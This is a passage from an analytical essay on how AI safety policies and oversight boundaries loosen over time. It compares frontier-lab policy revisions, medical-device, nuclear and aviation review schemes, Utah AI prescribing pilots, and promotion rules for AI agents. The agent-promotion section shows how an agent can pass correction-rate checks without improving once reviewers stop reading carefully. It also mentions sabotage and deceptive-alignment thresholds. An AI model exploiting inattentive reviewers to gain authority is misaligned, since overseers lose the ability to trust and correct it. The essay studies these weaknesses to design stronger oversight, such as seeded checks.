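| 2.0 | No threshold for AI research | A threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development | Progress might outpace testing |
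| 2.0 | Tests specified in advance, with a three-month interval | A reasoned case that the model is far enough from the threshold, with a six-month interval | Fixed tests go out of date, and three months led to rushed work |
| 2.1, March 2025 | One threshold for AI research | Two, for automating entry-level research and for dramatically speeding up progress | To clarify which safeguards each requires |
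| 2.2, May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state | The main threats depend little on insiders stealing a model |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Plans for Anthropic, and recommendations for the industry that it won't promise to follow alone | A lone pause could let less careful developers set the pace |
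| 3.1, April 2026 | A research threshold at "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress" in one year | The same doubling, explicitly of AI capabilities and not of researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording ambiguous |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic consulted its Long-Term Benefit Trust on outside reviewers | The trust approves the reviewers and can demand an outside review | None in the notice |

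Version 2.0 tightened the policy by adding the research threshold, but it also relaxed rules that Anthropic had just failed to meet. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy called for. The new version doubled the interval between tests and dropped the buffer. Anthropic's reasons were sensible, since teams were rushing and nobody could predict such a buffer with confidence. Even so, it changed the rules to fit its practice, as the purchasing panel would if it raised the limit because the manager had stopped reading the orders.

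The evidence needed to rule out that a model has reached a threshold changed from a fixed test to an argument. An argument can be stricter, because the developer has to show that the model is safe enough and can't just report that a test found no danger. But outsiders can more easily tell whether a model failed a fixed test than whether an argument is weak. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5.

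Version 3.0 followed two weeks later. It dropped the entry-level threshold and partly replaced it with a broader one for models with opportunities for serious sabotage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In a larger change, Version 3.0 turned that commitment into a recommendation to the whole industry.

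Version 3.0 also added requirements that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months and acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress. These goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic has met some of them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards almost three months before the target date.

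Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out two ways of crossing the research threshold. Anthropic's models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Alternatively, AI progress could double in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If AI normally becomes nine times more effective in a year, through more computing power and better methods, the threshold is a year in which it becomes

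$$9^2 = 81$$

times more effective. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably fall short of that, so the reading that Anthropic chose in version 3.1 sets the threshold later than the alternative would have. Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. The wording now matters a great deal, because METR's assessment in October 2026 pointed to a possible doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic. Crossing the threshold would make an outside review compulsory for any Risk Report with significant redactions.

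Between versions 3.0 and 3.4, some other requirements became stricter and others looser. Anthropic now has to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. But it used to share unredacted reports with all regular-clearance staff, and now promises them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Version 3.0 also required feedback from "separate internal reviewers", while version 3.4 requires only internal feedback.

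The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons became stricter in one way and looser in another. It used to apply to models that significantly helped teams backed by experts to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now covers damage comparable to COVID-19, but only if the model can substitute for a world-leading specialist. Each threshold covers cases that the other doesn't, so this is a lateral change in Shajari's sense.

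### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, a rule that applied to the risk left after safeguards. The new version allows OpenAI to release a model with "High" capability if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the change as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for minimising them. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas and that its list of changes was incomplete.

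OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement at two levels. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the higher one, "Critical". One way to reach it is for AI to make progress five times as fast as before for several months, whereas Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speed-up. Seven months at the fivefold rate would contain about three years of ordinary progress. The critique adds that OpenAI never defines the generation of progress it would measure, and that no outside evaluator tested GPT-5.5 for self-improvement. It suggests a halt when METR's time horizon, measured by an independent body, reaches two months. OpenAI's lower level triggers security controls earlier, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities.

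That gap became important in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In a separate announcement, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI treated this uncertainty as a reason to act, whereas Anthropic had decided in February that its model was below the threshold despite having doubts. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework.

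Google DeepMind has mostly added to its Frontier Safety Framework. The first version, from May 2024, set capability levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Version 2.0 added deceptive alignment, the risk that a model only appears to share its developers' aims. With version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that can speed up AI research, because these models can be dangerous before public release. Version 3.0 also narrowed the framework's definitions to focus on the most serious threats.

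Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) followed in April and merged the sections on misalignment and AI research. An analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes its new "tracked" capability levels and stronger security standard. The analysis calls the new governance section thin, because the company itself still decides whether a model has reached a level. It also points out that this was the only version Google DeepMind published without a press release.

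### How one company's weaker safeguards can excuse another's

OpenAI's second framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's main changes include no such clause, but ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* reports that the company thinks its security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly.

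Anthropic's version 3.0 makes three commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

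When Anthropic has no clear lead, one careless competitor is enough to suspend its duty to delay, while one careful competitor creates only a duty to make an effort. This asymmetry is like that of a ratchet. Anthropic may still pause for other reasons. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on risks that rivals would create anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

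Suppose two companies each promise to keep their safeguards stronger than the other's. If both can measure safeguards accurately, neither can use the other's to justify falling below it, so the decline stops at the level of the weaker company. But much of a rival's security is secret. Say each company believes the other's safeguards are 10% weaker than they are, and sets its own 5% above that estimate (all invented figures). Each move then leaves its safeguards at

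$$0.90 \times 1.05 = 0.945$$

of the other company's level. After ten moves, five by each company, safeguards have fallen to about 57% of where they began, although both companies sincerely believed throughout that they were the more careful one.

The condition about overall risk may not stop this decline, because each company compares its next step with a world that already includes the earlier steps. Feng and colleagues' simulated software got worse in the same way when each version only had to match the one before. A fixed starting point would expose the total change, and so would an outsider who could inspect both companies' safeguards. Anthropic's duty to report absolute risk also helps, though it doesn't set a maximum.

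A legal minimum would also stop the decline, since one company's violation doesn't release the others from complying. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law allows developers to loosen their frameworks, but it makes the loosening visible by requiring them to publish the new version and justify any material change.

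It is unclear whether such a chain has begun. OpenAI adopted its clause ten months before Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment, but Anthropic did not cite that clause as a reason. It wrote that it wanted to prepare for a situation it feared but that had "not yet arisen", in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones carry on. Competition could have led both companies to the same conclusion independently.

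### Learning from experience or giving way to pressure?

Developers defend their revisions partly by saying that they specified the early thresholds badly. This is convincing for some changes. Anthropic set its threshold for self-copying models before it understood the threat well, and the phrase "compress two years of progress into one" had two meanings. A company that could never correct such mistakes would have a worse policy and less reason to set ambitious thresholds.

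The other defence is that unilateral commitments fail. Anthropic holds that the total risk from all developers is what matters, and that a responsible company that stops loses its ability to do safety research while the others continue. In a press statement quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily think the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

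Critics reply that a constraint is useful only if it holds when it becomes hard to keep. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls conversations in which Anthropic's employees never described the policy as conditional on other companies' actions, and calls the change massive. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, fear that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but still prefer honesty to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

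Some revisions came suspiciously close to a model release, though the timing may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI published its second framework the day before it released o3, and Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. These companies release models so often that many revisions will fall close to a release by chance, and a company may also want its policy settled before it tests an important model. Karnofsky had been pushing for the version 3.0 changes for about a year, so the difficulty of ruling out a threshold for Opus 4.6 can't have started the rewrite, though it may have added urgency.

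Barkett and colleagues proposed checking whether revisions follow new safety information or moves by competitors. By that measure, most of version 2.0 looks like learning, because Anthropic had discovered problems with its tests. The end of the unconditional commitment looks like a response to competition, and Anthropic says so. Ending the commitment may still be the right decision if a lone pause would make the world less safe. But any developer can make that argument at any time, so it isn't enough to justify a particular relaxation.

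The pauses of 2026 complicate the critics' case. OpenAI stopped its largest planned training run after a threshold in its framework became relevant. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory. Anthropic was therefore still willing to pause after it had stopped promising to do so, although it can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes.

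OpenAI's next framework should be more informative, because the company is rewriting its rules just as one of them has begun to constrain it. If the new version keeps the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and specifies the missing safeguards, the revision would look like learning. If it moves the threshold beyond Astra's abilities without new evidence that they are safe, critics will have a strong example.

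### A shared limit that can move

If unilateral commitments fail, developers could agree on common ones. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

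Their suggested measure is *perplexity*, which OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that training a model to predict text is the main source of its intelligence, and that developers can compare their progress on it. If $p_i$ is the probability that a model gave to the $i$-th word of a text before seeing it, then over $n$ words

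$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Better models have lower scores, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity. (In practice, models predict fragments of words, and developers would have to use the same text.)

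Anthropic's chief science officer replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected to perplexity as the basis for a limit. Perplexity is measured after a model's first stage of training, before the reinforcement learning in which the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game, and that a limit on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A company could stop just short of the agreed perplexity and keep making the model more capable by other means.

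These objections count more against using perplexity as the only measure than against using it at all. Kaplan says Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several. A METR employee quoted there thinks perplexity is a better guide than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration has come from using computing power more efficiently.

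The proposal improves on competitor clauses because a developer would have to justify each increase with evidence about its own safeguards and could not cite a rival's weakness. But it specifies no initial limit, no one to check compliance and no penalty, so a developer that wanted a higher limit might again decide for itself whether the increase was justified. It also describes how limits would rise, but not when they would fall. And if a limit is set relative to human ability, and people who work with AI tools count as more capable, each generation of AI could help to raise the limit for the next.

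In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but calls for required risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He prefers legislation that would bind every developer, though Anthropic has begun with a voluntary rule. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). A fixed delay restrains fast progress more than slow progress, since 14 days would add 14% to a 100-day development cycle but double a 14-day one.

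## Review designs that make each widening justify itself

Delays and voluntary limits can slow a series of widenings, but they don't require anyone to show that a particular widening is safe. Regulators of medical devices, nuclear reactors and airliners have dealt with this problem for decades, because manufacturers and operators keep asking them to allow a little more. Their rules, and newer ones for AI agents, are each meant to prevent a specific error, such as comparing each widening only with the previous one or trusting a reviewer who has stopped reading the requests.

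### A baseline that stays put

In the United States, most medical devices that need clearance reach the market through the *510(k)* process. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that the manufacturer has to show that its device is at least as safe and effective as one already legally on sale, called the *predicate*. This standard is known as "substantial equivalence". The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an even older device, so the chain can go back a long way.

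*Left to Their Own Devices* uses the term "predicate creep" for what can happen along such a chain, and gives an example. In 1995, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a computerised test for illicit drugs. In 2005, it cleared software that helps to diagnose autoimmune disorders, with the drug test as the predicate. That software was then the predicate for a 2008 test that identifies where in the body a tumour began. All three use a computer program to compare samples with a database. Going directly from a drug test to a cancer test would have looked strange, but no reviewer had to approve that step in a single proposal.

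Chains can be much longer than this. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. These counts are underestimates, because in 128 cases the public records didn't identify a device's predicates. If each of seven successive comparisons missed a 2% loss of performance, the newest device would be 13% worse than the first, even though each new device had counted as equivalent to its predecessor.

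AI devices use the same process. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 machine learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, of which 159 went through 510(k). The median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years. Of the 141 different predicates, 50 did not use machine learning, so in those cases reviewers compared a learned system with a conventional one. An earlier study of devices cleared from 2019 to 2021, *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), also found that more than a third originated from devices without AI. The AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates, especially in radiology.

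It is less clear whether these chains have harmed patients. By 2023, only a few recalls might have affected the AI components. That is mildly reassuring, but a device is recalled only if somebody notices a fault, and few studies would reveal one. The 510(k) process doesn't require testing on patients before clearance, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports a study that found only three of more than 1,300 authorised AI devices had been tested to see whether they improve patients' health. Faults can also pass down a chain. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that equivalence shows only that a device adds no new hazards to its predicate's, and cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a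 predicate that had been recalled.

The 510(k) process does save time, with a median review of 151 days for AI devices in 2024, compared with 372 days for De Novo, the other route those devices took. A recent predicate is also a sensible comparison for a small change, because an old one may be easy to beat, as it was in one of Feng and colleagues' simulations. A fixed baseline therefore works best when used alongside the latest predicate.

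For the purchasing agent, the fixed baseline would be the original safety case, the document in which the company argued that a $500 limit was safe and stated how many bad orders it would accept. If the panel reads that document at every review, then at the twelfth review it decides whether the agent should have a $7,276 limit when the evidence on file was for $500. Without the document, the panel decides only whether to raise the limit from $5,821 to $7,276.

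This design is vulnerable to a change of baseline. When the company switches to a new model, the old safety case no longer describes the system, and the easiest way to write a new one is to take the current limit as given and argue that the new model is no worse. The panel can prevent this by requiring any new safety case to justify the whole limit, as if the agent were starting with no permissions.

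### A budget for added risk

A fixed baseline shows how far a boundary has moved, but the panel also needs to know how far is too far. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives a method for this in Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998. Reactor operators often ask to change their licence terms, for example to test a pump less often or to keep a backup system out of service longer for repairs. The guide explains how to judge these requests by the risk they add.

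The company uses a probabilistic model of its plant to estimate the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the fuel. The guide then sorts requests by how much they would raise it:

| Increase in core damage frequency, per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, normally without needing the plant's total risk |
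| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below about 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Normally does not consider it |

The limits are ten times lower for accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early. A change also has to preserve several independent layers of protection and adequate safety margins, and the company has to monitor the effects of the change afterwards.

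The guide counters the ratchet by making each request partly a question about all the earlier ones. Ideally, the plant's risk model already includes every previous change, and the NRC's reviewers consider their cumulative effect and the trend. If $R_0$ is the original risk and $\Delta_i$ is the risk added by change $i$, a full cumulative budget would require

$$R_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i \le R_{\max}$$

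A change that reduces risk has a negative $\Delta$ and makes room for others.

Suppose the purchasing company expects to lose $1,000 a month to bad orders at a limit of $500, and has decided to accept at most $3,000. If losses grow in proportion to the limit, the first 25% raise adds only $250. Four raises bring the expected loss to $2,441 and the limit to $1,221. A fifth would bring the loss to $3,052, so the panel would have to refuse it or first reduce the risk elsewhere, perhaps by auditing prices or dropping unreliable suppliers. Staff who want a higher limit would then have a reason to propose narrowings, which they otherwise almost never do.

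An operator can weaken this kind of budget by dividing a large change into small ones. Twenty requests that each add 0.9 in a million would each fall in the most lenient category, but together they would add 18 in a million, nearly twice the largest single increase the NRC normally considers. The instruction to track cumulative effects is meant to catch this, but it relies on reviewers to apply it. An operator can also refine its risk model. If better data lower the estimated risk, the operator gains room for new changes even though the plant is the same.

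AI agents also have no equivalent of a reactor's risk model. Nuclear engineers can break a plant down into pumps, valves and power supplies with known failure rates, but nobody can list the ways a language model might misunderstand a request. A company can use audits to estimate routine losses such as overpayments, so a budget for those losses is practical. The budget entries for rare catastrophic actions would be guesses, and the precise-looking total might mislead the panel.

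### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

A panel that decides what counts as success after seeing the results can nearly always find a way to call them successful. It can instead set the stages of widening and the conditions for each one in advance, as aviation regulators did for twin-engine airliners.

From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at single-engine speed. This ruled out direct routes across much of the oceans. In 1985, the FAA began to allow approved airlines 120 minutes, and in 1988 it added a 180-minute stage. The scheme is called *ETOPS*, originally short for extended-range twin-engine operations. The airline needs approval, and so does the combination of aircraft and engine. An airline that wanted 180 minutes normally had to operate at 120 for about a year first.

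The main measure is how often engines shut down in flight. Under rules the FAA adopted in 2007, an airline calculates the rate for its ETOPS fleet over the previous twelve months, and the threshold becomes stricter as the permitted distance grows:

| Longest permitted diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours that trigger action |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes (207 in the North Pacific) | 0.03 |
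| Longer | 0.02 |

Let $r$ be the shutdown rate per engine hour and $T$ the length of the diversion in hours. In each hour of flight, the chance that one of the two engines stops is about $2r$, and the chance that the other then stops before the aircraft lands is about $rT$. The risk of losing both is therefore

$$2r \times rT = 2r^2T$$

per flight hour. At the threshold for 120 minutes, this is 1 in 100 million. At the threshold for 180 minutes, it is about 1 in 185 million. Airlines that wanted to fly further from an airport had to be reliable enough to reduce the overall risk, not just to keep it level. The purchasing panel would follow the same principle if it required a lower error rate at each higher limit.

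An airline that exceeds its threshold must search its whole operation for common causes and systemic errors, and report the results and any corrective action to the FAA within 30 days, but it does not automatically lose its permission. The FAA can also shorten the permitted distance. In 2018, it cut the limit for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140. The FAA had learned that compressor blades in those engines could fail if one engine had to run at high power for a long time after the other had stopped, and it acted without waiting for the shutdown rate to exceed a threshold.

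ETOPS had an advantage that few AI boundaries share. An engine works in much the same way however far it is from an airport, so ordinary flights over land provided good evidence about long flights over water, and airlines could test most of the next stage without entering it. The purchasing agent's orders for paper are much weaker evidence of how it would handle a contract for machinery.

The calculation also assumes that the two engines fail independently. In 1983, an Eastern Air Lines jet lost oil from all three of its engines because mechanics had refitted a part on each without its rubber O-rings. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely. ETOPS rules now restrict having the same mechanic work on the same system of both engines during one maintenance visit. Copies of an AI model are much more alike than two engines, and having different people maintain them can't make their failures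 independent.

Regulators can also allow applicants to skip stages. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 with FAA approval for 180 minutes, based on design analysis and unusually extensive testing instead of years of service at shorter distances. This turned out well, and it suggests regulators shouldn't insist on one kind of evidence. But it also means the stages limited approvals only to the extent that the FAA was willing to refuse a good argument for skipping them.

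### Utah's prescribing pilot

A recent AI example comes from Utah, where the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular rules so companies can test new products. In autumn 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments for adults who have not seen a doctor. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments, such as creams, and can't treat severe acne.

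Two public accounts describe how doctors' supervision loosens. One is a news report, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and the other is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*:

| Stage | News report | State's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 patients; a physician approves each prescription before it goes out | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
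| 2 | 500 patients; the AI prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily | After at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases", physicians review decisions weekly |
| 3 | Physicians review a sample weekly | Physicians review at least 10% monthly, plus every adverse event or disagreement |

A *hard stop* is a condition, such as pregnancy, severe acne or an age under 18, that requires the AI to stop or hand the patient to a doctor. The state's account covers this type of pilot in general, which may explain some of the differences. Still, it would matter a great deal if patient counts were the only conditions.

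A count of patients measures how much evidence there is but doesn't show how well the AI performed. An AI that prescribed the wrong cream to 20 of its first 100 patients would have the same count as one that made no errors. Even if there were no serious errors, by the rule of three, 100 patients would only rule out a serious error rate above about 3%, and 500 would only rule out a rate above about 0.6%. The evidence is much weaker for the hard stops. If 5% of patients have a condition that should stop the AI, the first 100 will include about five such cases, and an AI that handled all five correctly could still miss up to 45% of them in future. After 500 patients and 25 such cases, all handled correctly, the bound is still 11%. Nolla could get better evidence by testing its AI on hundreds of invented patients with hard-stop conditions before it treated any real ones.

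The state's conditions are better because they concern results, but doctors can agree with an AI that is wrong. Doctors who see the AI's recommendation first may go along with it, and both may overlook the same thing in a photograph. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, which is already above the required 95%. It would help to compare that figure with how often doctors agree with each other. Utah reported such a comparison in early data from another pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, and found that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

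A third pilot shows how a later stage can make up for a weak early one. Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to a fact sheet from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors review the AI's first 250 decisions before the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 98% of them. They then review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out and must agree with more than 99%. If doctors disagreed with the AI 3% of the time, it would have about a 13% chance of passing the first test, but less than a one in 10,000 chance of passing the second. But patients would already be receiving the second batch of prescriptions before anyone reviewed them.

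In Doctronic's pilot, an AI can renew nearly 200 medications. It was originally due to move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. That averages little more than one per drug, and most might have been for a few common drugs. Under the revised agreement, each group of medications moves to lighter supervision only after 250 prescriptions within that group, and the state still has to approve the move. The state also removed two drugs from the list. These changes show that review can narrow a pilot's boundary.

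Outside pressure may have contributed. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter to the state raising concerns about Doctronic's pilot and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce replied a day later in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the state before approval.

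But officials who can tighten a pilot's conditions can also relax them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes monthly meetings at which the state and the company discuss the data and whether the agreement needs adjusting. Companies will have reasons to ask for looser conditions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, which pays for very little of one doctor's time, let alone two doctors'. The state publishes its agreements, so outsiders can at least compare the original conditions with the current ones.

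### Promotion rules for agents

Some designers have turned staged approval into formulas for when an agent may do more. The most explicit are in *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), which gives an agent a separate level of authority for each skill. The agent begins by only observing, then drafts work that a person reviews in full, then proposes work that a person approves before it takes effect, and finally acts alone under monitoring. It needs only a person's permission to start drafting, but each later promotion must meet up to four conditions.

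The first three use non-overlapping windows of consecutive outputs. The *correction rate* $\rho$ is the share of outputs in a window that a person had to correct.

1. **Falling correction rate.** The current rate is lower than it was three windows ago: $\rho_t < \rho_{t-3}$.
2. **Low residual rate.** The current rate is at or below a fixed limit: $\rho_t \le \tau$.
3. **Quality score.** If a validated scoring system exists, a large enough share of the outputs reaches its pass mark.
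4. **Human authorisation.** A person explicitly approves the promotion, and the system records it.

These conditions have merits. The agent can't promote itself, good work on one skill doesn't count toward promotion on another, and a person can't promote an agent with a poor record. Demotion is automatic if corrections rise too far. But under the first condition, an agent that never needed a correction could not be promoted, because its corrections can't fall below zero. And since the rule is applied again in every window, an agent slightly worse than the limit allows will eventually pass by chance.

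The larger problem is that people produce the correction rate. Suppose the purchasing agent drafts 200 orders in each window, a tenth of them are always faulty, and the limit on corrections is 2%. The manager gradually stops reading (all figures are invented):

| | Window 1 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty orders | 20 | 20 |
| Share of orders the manager opens | 80% | 20% |
| Chance that she spots a fault in an order she opens | 75% | 50% |
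| Corrections | 12 | 2 |
| Correction rate | 6% | 1% |

The agent can meet all four conditions without having improved. Its correction rate has fallen and is below 2%. The quality score may not help, since a system that checks whether an order is complete and well explained will pass an overpriced order that is both. The remaining safeguard is human authorisation, which the manager who no longer reads the orders is likely to give.

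If the manager had instead opened every order and spotted 75% of the faults, she would have made 15 corrections in each window. The correction rate would have stayed at 7.5%, and the agent would have failed the first two conditions. As written, the rule promotes the agent only if its supervisor is careless.

Weber and Taneja are aware of this weakness. They write that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, and that the system should also monitor reviewers' attention. But the conditions for promotion don't include reviewers' attention.

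*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that repair faults in Microsoft's cloud network. They gain authority when five measures stay good enough for long enough, including the success rate, the time taken to fix a fault and how often people override the agent. The override rate is open to the same objection as the correction rate, and repair time doesn't measure safety. But the system also tests whether the network is healthy after each repair and reverses the change if it isn't, which doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Malik reports that the agents resolve more than 90% of well-understood faults without help, and that fewer than 5% of their repairs were unnecessary. The paper doesn't include the thresholds for promotion, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are.

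Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, propose four levels of trust for each skill and let only a person raise the level. They leave open how an agent's results should affect that decision. They also suggest that a company's first trial use "time-to-full-autonomy" as its headline measure, checked against how often the agent's work gets worse or has to be reversed. This measure could itself create a ratchet, because it makes full autonomy the goal, and a sensible decision to stop at the second level would count as failure.

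Very little evidence shows whether promotion rules work. Weber and Taneja ran a small trial, with 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI model as judge. Average answer quality rose from 0.72 to 0.96 out of 1 after they gave the system material about a professional's methods. It fell to 0.93 when the requests moved to a new topic, and recovered after the system changed its approach. The trial tested only answer quality, since no agent gained or lost authority, and the paper reports no confidence intervals. Larsen and Moghaddam's framework is untested, and Malik describes one company's system without comparing it with any other rule. A proper test would promote some agents under one rule and some under another, then have experts audit what they did when acting alone.

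### Seeded checks

The best way to find out whether a reviewer is paying attention is to plant errors for them to find. Weber and Taneja recommend these *seeded checks*, though they don't work out the details. For years, airport software has added fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and recorded whether the screener reacts. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers similarly replaced one of the prompts with a dangerous command.

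Suppose the purchasing company adds 20 orders with deliberate faults to each window. In the first, the manager would catch about 12 of them, or 60%. In the fourth, she would catch about two, or 10%. The company can then correct her record for what she missed:

$$\text{estimated fault rate} = \frac{\text{correction rate}}{\text{share of seeded faults caught}}$$

Dividing the observed fault rate by the detection rate gives 10% for both the first window (6% / 0.6) and the fourth (1% / 0.1), so the apparent improvement disappears. The estimate is rough, since someone who catches two of 20 seeded faults may have a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. But even a detection rate of 32% implies a fault rate above 3%, and the agent would fail a test that allows 2%.

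A promotion rule could also count a low correction rate only if the reviewer has recently caught most of the seeded faults. By the same arithmetic as for clean trials, a manager who caught 29 out of 29 probably misses no more than about 10% of similar faults. Seeded faults may also keep reviewers alert by making errors more frequent. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitor a system poorly when it is consistently reliable.

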